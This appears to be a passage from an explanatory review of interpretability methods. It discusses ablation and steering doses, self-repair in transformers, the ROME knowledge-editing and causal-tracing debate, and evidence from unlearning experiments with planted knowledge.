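Stronger steering can also make results harder to interpret. The team set Steerling's hazard concepts to 1, the top of the scale. That was 1.6 times higher than the highest activation of any concept in any case, and about 20 times higher than the usual level of the steered concepts. Training had not prepared the model for such values, so its behaviour under them is weak evidence of what the concepts normally do. The team recognised this problem and also tried values near the top of the range found in correctly flagged cases. This produced 19 corrections and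 24 losses, similar to the earlier result.

Setting a component to zero seems safer, since it adds nothing. But zero is a dose too, and sometimes an enormous one, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false and paired each statement with a near-copy of the opposite kind. Take a neuron with activation *a* on one statement and *a′* on its partner. Its midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a′*)/2 and its contrast is Δ = *a′* − *a*. Forcing the neuron to a value *v* then amounts to a dose of

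λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

At λ = 1, the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0, it has the midpoint value, where it carries no information about truth, and at λ = −1, it has the partner's value.

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting it to 0 to delete this information instead makes it signal "false" five times as strongly as the false statement does (λ = −5), because 0 is 5 below the midpoint and 4 is only 1 below. Setting it to the pair's average, 5, would remove the signal. An average over a whole dataset is less exact, because it is close to the midpoint overall but can be far off for pairs whose two values are close together.

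Neuroscientists have run into the same problem with living brains. In zebra finches, a small region called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which helps to generate the song. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, injected Nif in five birds with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like the babbling of young birds. The researchers destroyed Nif in five other birds. When these birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. They had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned the song by practice.

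To find out why, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side of the brain. Activity in HVC dropped at once and then recovered, and by the second day the song was reliably back to normal. The birds could produce their song without Nif, but the sudden loss of Nif had disrupted HVC until it adjusted.

The same paper reports a similar conflict in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined their timing, but rats with permanent damage there performed normally. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* says the researchers discovered this by accident, after Bence Ölveczky, the study's senior author, damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection.

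The songbird experiments also show how to check a manipulation well. The drug might have leaked into HVC, so the team injected the same dose slightly above Nif, nearer to HVC, and found no effect on the song. A third of the dose in Nif caused the same disruption as the full dose. The team also used an electric current to destroy Nif in 11 birds, examined the tissue afterwards, and based their main analysis on the four birds that had lost more than 80% of the region. Including the other seven could have hidden a real effect. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes the trade-off between sparing part of the target, which may lead researchers to underestimate its role, and going beyond its borders, which may lead them to exaggerate it.

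A language model with fixed weights cannot adjust as the finches did. Every ablation is sudden, so a collapse in performance may not mean that the removed component was performing the task. Training the model briefly after the ablation would most closely resemble a permanent lesion, although it would also give the model practice, which the finches did not have. A precaution that takes less compute is to replace a component's output with its output on another real input. This keeps each value within the range the model normally produces, though the combination of values may not occur naturally.

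### Was the same information available elsewhere?

Normal performance after a permanent lesion doesn't always prove that the region was dispensable. *Methods matter* describes two regions of the primate brain that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that lose one region have trouble only for a while, but the trouble lasts if they lose both. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that an animal can recover from a lesion either because the region was never directly involved or because another region took over. Nif in the finches fits the first explanation, and the eye-movement regions fit the second. Damaging one region and watching the animal's behaviour would not have distinguished the two cases.

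In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the SAE features that distinguish the default assistant voice of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from the characters it plays. They decided against ablation mainly because of redundancy, which they argue makes ablating a single feature understate its role. An SAE often splits one concept across several features (they assume two or three), so the others remain when researchers remove one. The model can also work out the same information at more than one token, so information ablated at one token can reappear from another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to.

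The argument is sound within limits. In the flattery example, if three features contribute to the praise, clamping one to zero may leave most of it in place. But the paper gives no figures for its preliminary check, and its argument depends heavily on the words "knew it was tied to". If researchers learn what a feature does by steering with it, and attribute every conflicting ablation result to redundancy, then no ablation can count as evidence against their interpretation of the feature.

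Steering and ablation also test different claims. Steering tests whether pushing along a feature's direction can produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model needs that feature to produce it. A model might never use a feature for flattery in ordinary conversation and still flatter when someone sets the feature to twice its highest natural value, as Danilov and colleagues did.

Their own control shows that a visible effect at that strength proves little by itself. They steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 36, 30 and 20 of these, respectively, passed the test for a consistent effect that the real features had to pass. However, most had incoherent effects, and none brought out the assistant's characteristic traits, whereas some of the real features did. The control therefore still supports the paper's claims about those particular features.

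Researchers can test for redundancy by ablating a whole group of related features at every token and at several layers, then training a new probe on the altered activations. If the probe still recovers the information, the ablation did not remove it. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that a suppressed behaviour can return even while the features stay close to their clamped values.

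### Did later layers compensate?

Compensation is the explanation that Basu and colleagues chose, and unlike the others it has been the subject of several years of measurement. The measurements rest on a distinction between two effects. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the model's score for the right next token, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The total effect of removing the component is how far that score changes once all the later layers have responded. Self-repair is the gap between them:

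self-repair = change in the score − change in the component's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind compensates for an ablated layer. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts. At middle layers, the rest of the network restored about 70% of the lost score. Part of this recovery came from later attention layers, which contributed more than before, and the rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer and now lowered it less. The paper warns that a weak ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant.

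In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several families of models and found that repair was common but varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost head, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction. Some of the repair occurs because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its length before computing its final scores. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. They suggest holding the divisor at its original value during the ablation and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length most.

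The clearest example of hidden backups comes from GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model. In a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model predict "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far the score for the right name exceeded the score for the wrong one. Removing all three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, which on its own would suggest that the heads contribute about a tenth of it. But the model also has eight known backup heads, and removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

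Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on the intact model cannot always reveal a backup head, because a completely dormant one can look exactly like a head that has nothing to do with the task. Their method removes the main heads first, then looks for heads whose removal matters more than it did before. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it identified the eight backups with a score of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method was not just responding to damage in general.

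Ahmad and colleagues dispute that deleting a component activates dormant ones. They varied the strength of the intervention smoothly instead of deleting components outright. In 68 of the 81 places they examined, the downstream response was roughly linear within the natural range of activations. Most of these were what they call counterweights, parts of the network that already oppose the signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. On this account, deleting a component reveals a cancellation that was already happening, including among the GPT-2 heads that earlier researchers had labelled as backups.

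The two accounts can predict the same ablation result but have different implications for the hypothesis. Suppose a component adds 10 to a score, but removing it lowers the score by only 3. If a dormant backup supplied the other 7, the intact model was relying on the component for all 10, and a researcher who wants to get rid of the behaviour must also remove the backup. If a counterweight had always cancelled 7 of the 10, the component's net contribution was only ever 3. The small effect then accurately measures how much the model's output depends on the component, and there is no hidden backup to restore the behaviour.

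Both mechanisms may operate in one model. In *Pythia-410M*, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information, one at a time. With each removal, the backup heads responded more strongly and the heads that normally suppress copied words suppressed them less, until almost no suppression was left by the tenth. Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task at a single answer token, and selected parts of the network whose link to words like "true" and "false" they could already see in the weights. Their straight lines are good evidence about those parts but do not rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

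A team whose ablation has failed can run the same test under either account. They can repeat the ablation while holding the later components at the outputs they had in the intact model. If the behaviour now changes much more, compensation was hiding the effect.

### A fundamental limit or an ineffective dose?

These measurements make compensation an unlikely explanation for the lack of effect in the medical study. Wherever researchers have measured self-repair over many prompts, it has been partial and uneven, but in the medical study all 144 verdicts stayed the same, at two strengths and for random features as well as chosen ones. A clamp that didn't change the activations enough to matter, either because of a bug or because the target values were too small, explains this better. If that is what happened, the failure should not change confidence in the hazard features.

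The steering results are more informative, but problems with the scoring make them harder to interpret. The team counted a hazard as flagged if the model's answer contained a phrase such as "call your doctor". The model often gave its warning in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and the search missed it. With a better search, the unsteered model flagged 105 of the 144 hazards instead of 65, so about 40 of the 79 recorded misses were probably scoring errors.

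Basu and colleagues say that this doesn't bias their estimates, because they scored steered and unsteered answers the same way. But they also built the steering vector by comparing "caught" cases with "missed" ones. If half the missed cases differed only in wording, the vector may partly represent a way of addressing the reader, and an answer that switched from "the patient's provider" to "your doctor" would have counted as a corrected error. The paper also gives no results for steered answers to the 256 benign cases, so a vector that made the model recommend a doctor to everyone would have scored very well.

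The gap that the interventions were meant to close is also less certain. The team gets 53 percentage points by subtracting the share of hazards the model flagged from the probe's score, but that score is not a detection rate. With the better search, the same subtraction gives 25 points. The probe also scored 0.96 at layer 0, where the model has done hardly any processing. Much of what it detects may therefore be the vocabulary of the cases rather than the model's judgement about danger.

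The study shows that nobody should rely on these interventions, as the team built them, to catch medical emergencies. It is much weaker evidence for a fundamental limit. Two of the four arms were nearly the same experiment, and their effect was still rising when the team stopped. Of the other two, one was mostly noise and one may never have affected the model. Orgad and colleagues attribute the gap between understanding models and fixing them to more ordinary causes, including research incentives and a habit of studying single next-token predictions when real use involves whole answers.

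The team has published its code and the physician-written cases, and anyone can download Qwen 2.5 7B. So another group could settle the question about the clamp by running the model on a few cases with and without it and comparing the layer-14 activations.

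## What do editing experiments show about where knowledge is stored?

An intervention can work and still be evidence against the idea behind it. This happened with knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to change its answer to one factual question. ROME, the best-known method, is based on a claim about where models store facts. Its edits usually succeed, but they work about as well in places where the model does not seem to store the fact, according to the researchers' own measurements.

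### Tracing a fact through a model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
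2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one saved activation back at a chosen token and layer, then let the model compute the rest.

The effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

P(answer | noised subject, activation restored) − P(answer | noised subject)

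Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Around that location, restoring the output of the MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

The team hypothesized from this that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Attention heads in later layers would then copy the result to the end of the prompt. The team also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well.

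### The rank-one edit

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues tried to write a new fact into a single MLP block. ROME, the method they built for this, treats the block's second weight matrix W as a memory. A key vector *k* stands for the subject, a value vector *v* stands for what the model recalls about it, and W*k* = *v*. An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key. The researchers run short texts that end with the subject through the model and average the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token. This gives *k*\*.
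2. Find the value. They search by gradient descent for an output vector *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes "[subject] is a".
3. Insert the pair by a rank-one change to the matrix:

W becomes W + Λ(C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v*\* − W*k*\*) / ((C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*, because the added term contributes *v*\* − W*k*\*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it minimises the disturbance to other memories.

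The team tested ROME on CounterFact, their own set of 21,919 false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of tests, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, it still gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before editing. In one case, the team changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then generated text crediting Curie with inventing the first vaccine, but it did not describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a doctor.

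The team also edited at different layers. Edits to the middle layers, where the average tracing effect was also high, carried over best to reworded prompts. The team took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### A prediction that failed

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit to that fact should work best where its tracing effect is largest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact statements that it completed correctly. They traced each fact and then edited it with ROME at each of nine layers, starting from the unedited model each time.

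Both of their measures are fractions of the largest possible change:

tracing effect = [P(true | noised, restored) − P(true | noised)] / [P(true | clean) − P(true | noised)]

rewrite score = [P(new | after edit) − P(new | before edit)] / [1 − P(new | before edit)]

Here "true" is the correct answer and "new" is the false answer the edit is meant to produce. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was about zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

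The edits worked, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. However, the prediction of where they would work best was wrong.

Scores this high leave little variation for any theory of location to predict. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. ROME writes the new fact at the subject's last token, and only attention heads in later layers can carry it from there to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. An edit at the last layer has no later heads to carry it. The largest effect of location in this experiment is therefore probably due to the route the information must take, not to where it is stored.

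Near-perfect scores can't be the whole explanation, because tracing also explained little of the variation when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on reworded prompts, where results varied much more. Layer alone explained 27.9% of the variance in those scores, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. The conclusion also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

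The earlier team saw a match because they compared averages. Suppose half of all facts trace to layer 3 and half to layer 9, while edits always work best at layer 6. If the peaks are broad, the average tracing curve will also be highest near layer 6, even though no single fact peaks there.

### Five versions of the edit

Inserting a falsehood may be the wrong way to test a method that locates true facts. So Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, using ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers) and two forms of ordinary fine-tuning. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest increase in R² from tracing across the four editing methods.

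| Task | Aim of the edit | Largest gain in R² |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | The model answers "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | The model gives the answer it gave when the subject was noised | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | "Spain" becomes less probable | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | "Spain" becomes more probable | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | The model answers "Spain" even when the subject is noised | 0.032 |

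Only fact forcing showed a noticeable link, and only with fine-tuning. With ROME the gain was 0.003. Fact forcing has little practical use, because there is no need for a model to answer questions about noise, but it is the task most similar to causal tracing. Even there, using an early-to-middle layer for every fact would work better than choosing layers from the tracing results. The erasure result is more worrying in practice, because one would expect a map of storage to help most with removing something.

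### Three explanations

Causal tracing may fail to find where facts are stored, but the editing results can't settle this. Edits succeeded almost everywhere, so a success was about as likely at a layer that did not hold the fact as at one that did, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. Successful edits in the middle layers are therefore weak evidence for the tracing results, though the original argument treated them as confirmation. The missing correlation between tracing results and edit success is also much weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, since even a perfect map of storage could not predict differences that barely exist. The scores on reworded prompts are somewhat better evidence against tracing.

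Tests of tracing that don't involve editing are more useful here. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the same facts under different wordings. The Eiffel Tower's location traced to layer 16, 12 or 20, and the Space Needle's to layer 18 or 14. These are only a few examples, and some of the spread may come from imprecise tracing, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. But a gap of eight layers is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model stores the fact in one layer.

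Tracing is more reliable at a coarser scale. ROME works best at the subject's last token, as tracing suggested. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found the same early-to-middle MLP region in models that write by filling in blanks over several rounds instead of from left to right. Two other localization methods also pointed to that region. The best layers for editing overlapped with it but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing them.

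Hase and colleagues favour a different explanation, that tracing identifies the activations that carry a fact to the answer, while editing identifies places where changing the weights can alter the answer. Fact forcing gives this some support, because the link between tracing results and editing success grew when the edit used the same noised input as the tracing. But tracing results still explained only about 3% of the variance in editing success, so the noise can't be the main difference between tracing and editing.

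The results most directly support a third explanation, that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and ROME searches for an addition that produces the new answer despite what the other layers add. That would explain why edits work at layers where tracing finds little. It also fits the original conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. Hase and colleagues still find it puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage.

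Overriding is compatible with either of the other explanations. A fact may be stored where tracing locates it, and an edit elsewhere may still override it. To test tracing directly, researchers need a model in which they already know where a fact is stored. Some unlearning testbeds provide such models.

### Good edits at random locations

In many localization studies, researchers treat a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right component. Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that this inference can mislead even with a random control.

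Researchers repeated an experiment that makes Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. The method trains a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. It then takes the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds to each the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. The researchers tested the edited model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Editing the 16 selected heads produced much higher combined scores for truthful and informative answers than editing sets of 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

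The selected heads' advantage over random heads may be weaker evidence that they are special than it looks, because the probes and the added vectors came from the same activations. Where a probe does badly, the difference between the averages may be mostly noise, so the random heads may have had worse edits as well as worse locations.

To separate the two, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained a change that makes true answers more probable relative to false ones. If *r* is the residual stream that the unedited layer would pass on, the edited layer passes on

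*r* + (*a*·*o*) Σ W*ₕb*ₕ

Here *o* is the output of all the heads in that layer, joined into one vector, and *b*ₕ is the vector added at head *h*. *W*ₕ is the matrix that carries the head's output into the stream, and *a* is a trained vector that sets the strength for each input. The pair confined the edit to certain heads by keeping *b*ₕ at zero for all the others.

At the 16 selected heads, this edit did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, which here meant training a similar change to the attention output in every layer. It often did just as well at random heads, the same ones on which the standard recipe had failed. The pair then picked 24 heads at random and edited each one alone. Five of these edits matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

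These single-head edits are less local than they sound because the restriction applies to *b*ₕ but not to *a*. The strength of an edit that writes through one head can still depend on the output of all 32 heads in the layer. Edits to the other 19 heads did not work as well, so location does matter when the edit is this small. The probe-selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, the success of edits to 16 particular heads does not show that truthfulness is located there.

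Comparing the two edits at the same random heads shows that an intervention can fail because the edit was poor, even when the location was fine. A team that had tried only the standard recipe would have wrongly concluded that those heads have little influence on truthfulness.

When a thoroughly trained edit fails, the edit itself is less likely to be at fault, so the failure is stronger evidence about the location. Success is only weak evidence of what the location normally does, because training can add a behaviour to a part of the model that ordinarily has no role in it.

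Park and Jo diagnosed a failed edit and repaired it without changing its location in the model. Their edits to fill-in-the-blank models worked when the new answer was one token long but got much worse as answers grew longer. The matching left-to-right models had far less trouble. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", they had optimised the edit for a prompt followed by two blanks. But a fill-in-the-blank model may fill in one of the words first, and the edit had not been optimised for the half-finished answer that results. Including half-finished answers in the optimisation recovered much of the lost performance. If Park and Jo had blamed the location, they would have searched other layers for a fault that lay in how they trained the edit.

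### Edits that change a fact but not its consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, checked whether models edited to hold a new fact can also draw the inferences a person would. For example, after an edit that gives Prince a brother named Nicholas Carminowe, the model should name Prince as Carminowe's sibling and say what Prince's brother did for a living. It should also name Carminowe when asked for the brother of "the founder of Paisley Park Records" or "Prince Roger Nelson". It should still list Tyka Nelson as a sister and give the same answer as before for Prince's mother.

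The team counted only edits that had worked and only follow-up questions that the model could answer correctly beforehand. The editing methods' average accuracy was still only between 38% and 66%. When questions used an alternative name for the subject, accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. It was much lower on questions about the logical consequences of an edit, especially for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

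A much simpler method, which left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", did better. On LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. So the model could work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but the edit had not put the fact into the weights in an equally usable form. The comparison is a little uneven because each method was tested only on questions that followed from its own successful edits.

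Edits do particularly poorly on reversed questions. Researchers who re-examined ROME in 2024 found that it could change facts about capital cities in at least 96% of cases, but the reversed statement changed to match in only about a quarter to a third. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction and that changing both takes two edits. Synonyms also caused failures. In tests on people's fields of work, the new answer persisted after a change to a synonym only 52% to 58% of the time.

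The same re-examination also tested an older, bolder claim, that individual "knowledge neurons" in the MLP blocks store facts. The method for finding these neurons works equally well for grammar. It picks out one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less probable, but it reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't a plural word but often appears with plural nouns. The neuron seems to respond to words that tend to occur together, which falls well short of storing a rule or a fact. Editing such neurons also had little effect on the model's answers. When Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit.

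### How much of the success was in the scoring?

The edits also look less successful when the model has to answer in its own words. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Earlier evaluations had reported success rates of about 96%, but under ordinary question-answering conditions the average on Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5%. Two methods that add outside memory lowered this average, and ROME scored 58.5%.

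Most of the gap came from two scoring practices. In the older tests, the scoring program fed the model the correct earlier words of the answer, so one mistake could not lead to another. It also cut the output to the length of the correct answer. When Llama-3-8b, edited with ROME, wrote without being fed the correct words, a judge model marked 95.4% of its answers correct if they were cut to length, but only 47.8% if they ran until the model stopped on its own. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave the right name and then kept repeating it. Another answer began correctly with "April 1st" but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

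This provides little evidence about where models store facts, because the edit and its location were the same under both kinds of scoring. It does weaken the argument that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored, since part of the "success" was getting the first few words right.

Repeated editing had even worse results. After 1,000 sequential ROME edits, each of three models answered only about 0.1% of the edited questions correctly, and almost none of the unrelated ones. Yang and colleagues found that new MEMIT edits quickly disrupted earlier ones. If each edit replaced only one entry in a memory, a thousand edits should not do this much damage. But the damage doesn't rule out that facts are stored in the edited layer, because many subjects' keys overlap there and edits could therefore interfere with one another.

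### Suppressed or overwritten?

When an edit changes an answer but not what follows from it, the old fact may still be in the model. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that after a ROME edit, the original answer was still among the model's ten most probable next tokens in 46% of cases. This is only modest evidence that the old fact survives, since an answer of the right type, such as a well-known city, may rank in the top ten anyway.

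*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The researchers used 3,000 edits to different facts to train a single mask that sets some of the weights in the edited matrix to zero, then applied it to edits it had not been trained on. In GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the edited layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer again in 82% of unseen ROME edits, compared with 79% for a LLaMA model and 68% for a Qwen model. The mask cannot have learned 1,700 facts that were not in its training data, so the model must still have held most of the original answers in some form.

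Their explanation is that the edit writes an abnormally strong signal into the residual stream. Attention heads in later layers then pick up this signal at the expense of the original fact, while the later MLP blocks work much as before. When the team kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They call the masked weights necessary for editing, which is too strong, because more than a third of the edits still succeeded. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovers original answers from models edited with MEMIT by adding a prefix to the prompt, without changing the weights.

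These results are not very surprising, because ROME's edit adds a term to W while keeping the old matrix in the sum, and it doesn't change the other layers. If those layers also help to recall the fact, the edit can only outweigh them. The results therefore favour the override explanation for the failed prediction about layers.

Holmov and colleagues' further claim that suppression explains why edits do not spread to related facts is only partly convincing. If the old fact were simply resurfacing, edited models should mostly give their old answers to follow-up questions. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models and found the old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, the model declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant.

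An overly strong new signal could explain some of those errors. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tested questions that take two steps, such as asking for the country of the city where a landmark stands. After an edit to the first step, the model often gave the new city as its final answer instead of the country. This happened in up to 55.8% of cases, compared with 3.2% in the unedited model.

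Barez and colleagues credit the milder side effects of newer editors, such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, to a better understanding of how models represent knowledge in activation space. So interpretability has helped editing even though maps of individual facts have not. Holmov's team did not test these editors, which may overwrite facts or only suppress them with less damage.

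## What does failed unlearning show?

A knowledge edit gives a model a new answer to a question. Unlearning is more demanding, because the model should end up as if it had never seen the information. Developers may want to remove a person's phone number, or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Retraining a large model without that data costs too much, so developers try to remove the knowledge from the trained model.

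Many methods first pick out the weights that seem to hold the knowledge and then train only those. One training step is

θ becomes θ − η(*m* ⊙ ∇L), with L = α*R* − γ*F*

θ is the weights and η is the step size. *F* is the model's error on the data it should forget (the forget set), and *R* is its error on the data it should keep (the retain set), so training raises *F* and lowers *R*. This loss is called gradient difference, and other methods use other losses. The mask *m* is 1 for weights that may change and 0 for all others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

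The mask reflects a hypothesis about which weights store the knowledge, and the loss determines how training changes those weights. If the phone number survives, the mask may have covered the wrong weights, or the loss may have failed to remove the number from the right ones. The number may also never have been confined to a small set of weights.

### Clean answers and hidden knowledge

Like an edited model, an unlearned one can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) examined vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts, and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model ran. Ablating the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the model harder to trick into revealing it.

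But a localization method had picked those vectors. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) object that this sort of test is circular. If researchers score one localization method against another's choices, they learn only whether the two agree. In an ordinary model, nobody knows where training stored a phone number, so researchers can't check the mask against the true location.

### Planting knowledge in known weights

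Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the location before the model saw the data. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding a few parts of the model such as the last two layers. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups served as the forget set and three as the retain set.

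The location is known in the sense that the personal data could change only the planted weights, but the model still needs the rest of the network to read a question and produce the answer.

The team tested three existing methods and an "oracle" that is given the true mask. They scored each method by how well its changes to the weights separated planted weights from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They computed several versions of this score and reported the best one for each method. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

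| Method | Answer tokens still correct, forget set | Answer tokens still correct, retain set | Localization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO trains the model to give unwanted answers a lower probability, with the largest updates for those that are still likely. MemFlex trains only the modules where the gradients from the forget and retain data point in different directions. The oracle uses plain gradient difference and changes only the weights in the true mask, so its high score is guaranteed by design.

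A model can give good answers after unlearning even when the method's localization score is at chance. On email addresses in the larger model, MemFlex matched the oracle in forgetting (1.6%), in retained answers (100%) and in its small loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but its localization score was 0.500. Among the measures of the model's answers, the main warning sign was that the probability of the retained answers had dropped to almost zero.

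The chance-level scores are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, though. The team scattered the masks at random over individual weights, so every layer and module holds about the same share of planted weights. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose which layers or modules to edit, and that choice can't separate the planted weights from the rest. Their scores were no higher when measured only inside the modules they edited, but even there a method would have to pick out individual weights placed at random.

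The team also trained the unlearned models briefly on other people's data to see whether the forgotten details came back. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted relearning as well as the oracle did, even though its localization score was only about 0.515. Precise targeting is therefore not necessary for resisting this kind of relearning. But SimNPO's resistance may have come partly from general damage to the model, since it lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points.

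### Was it the location that helped the oracle?

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But besides being given the location, the oracle uses a different loss from the other methods and can change only about 15% of the eligible weights. The paper reports no results for gradient difference without a mask or with a random mask of equal size, so either the loss or the restriction could account for some of the oracle's advantage.

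LACUNA gives the people to be remembered their own weights, so the oracle can't overwrite their details. A random mask of the same size would cover about 15% of those weights, and testing one would also show the effect of this separation. Ordinary training doesn't reserve weights in this way, so the oracle's perfect retention may not carry over to ordinary models.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had already run this kind of control in a different setup, in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They first trained a model on 90% of a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. They then trained it on the remaining pairs, updating only a random 10% of the value vectors (the columns of the second weight matrix in each MLP block). Finally, they made the model unlearn these remaining pairs twice with the same loss, once by changing those same vectors and once by changing an equal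 number of random vectors elsewhere.

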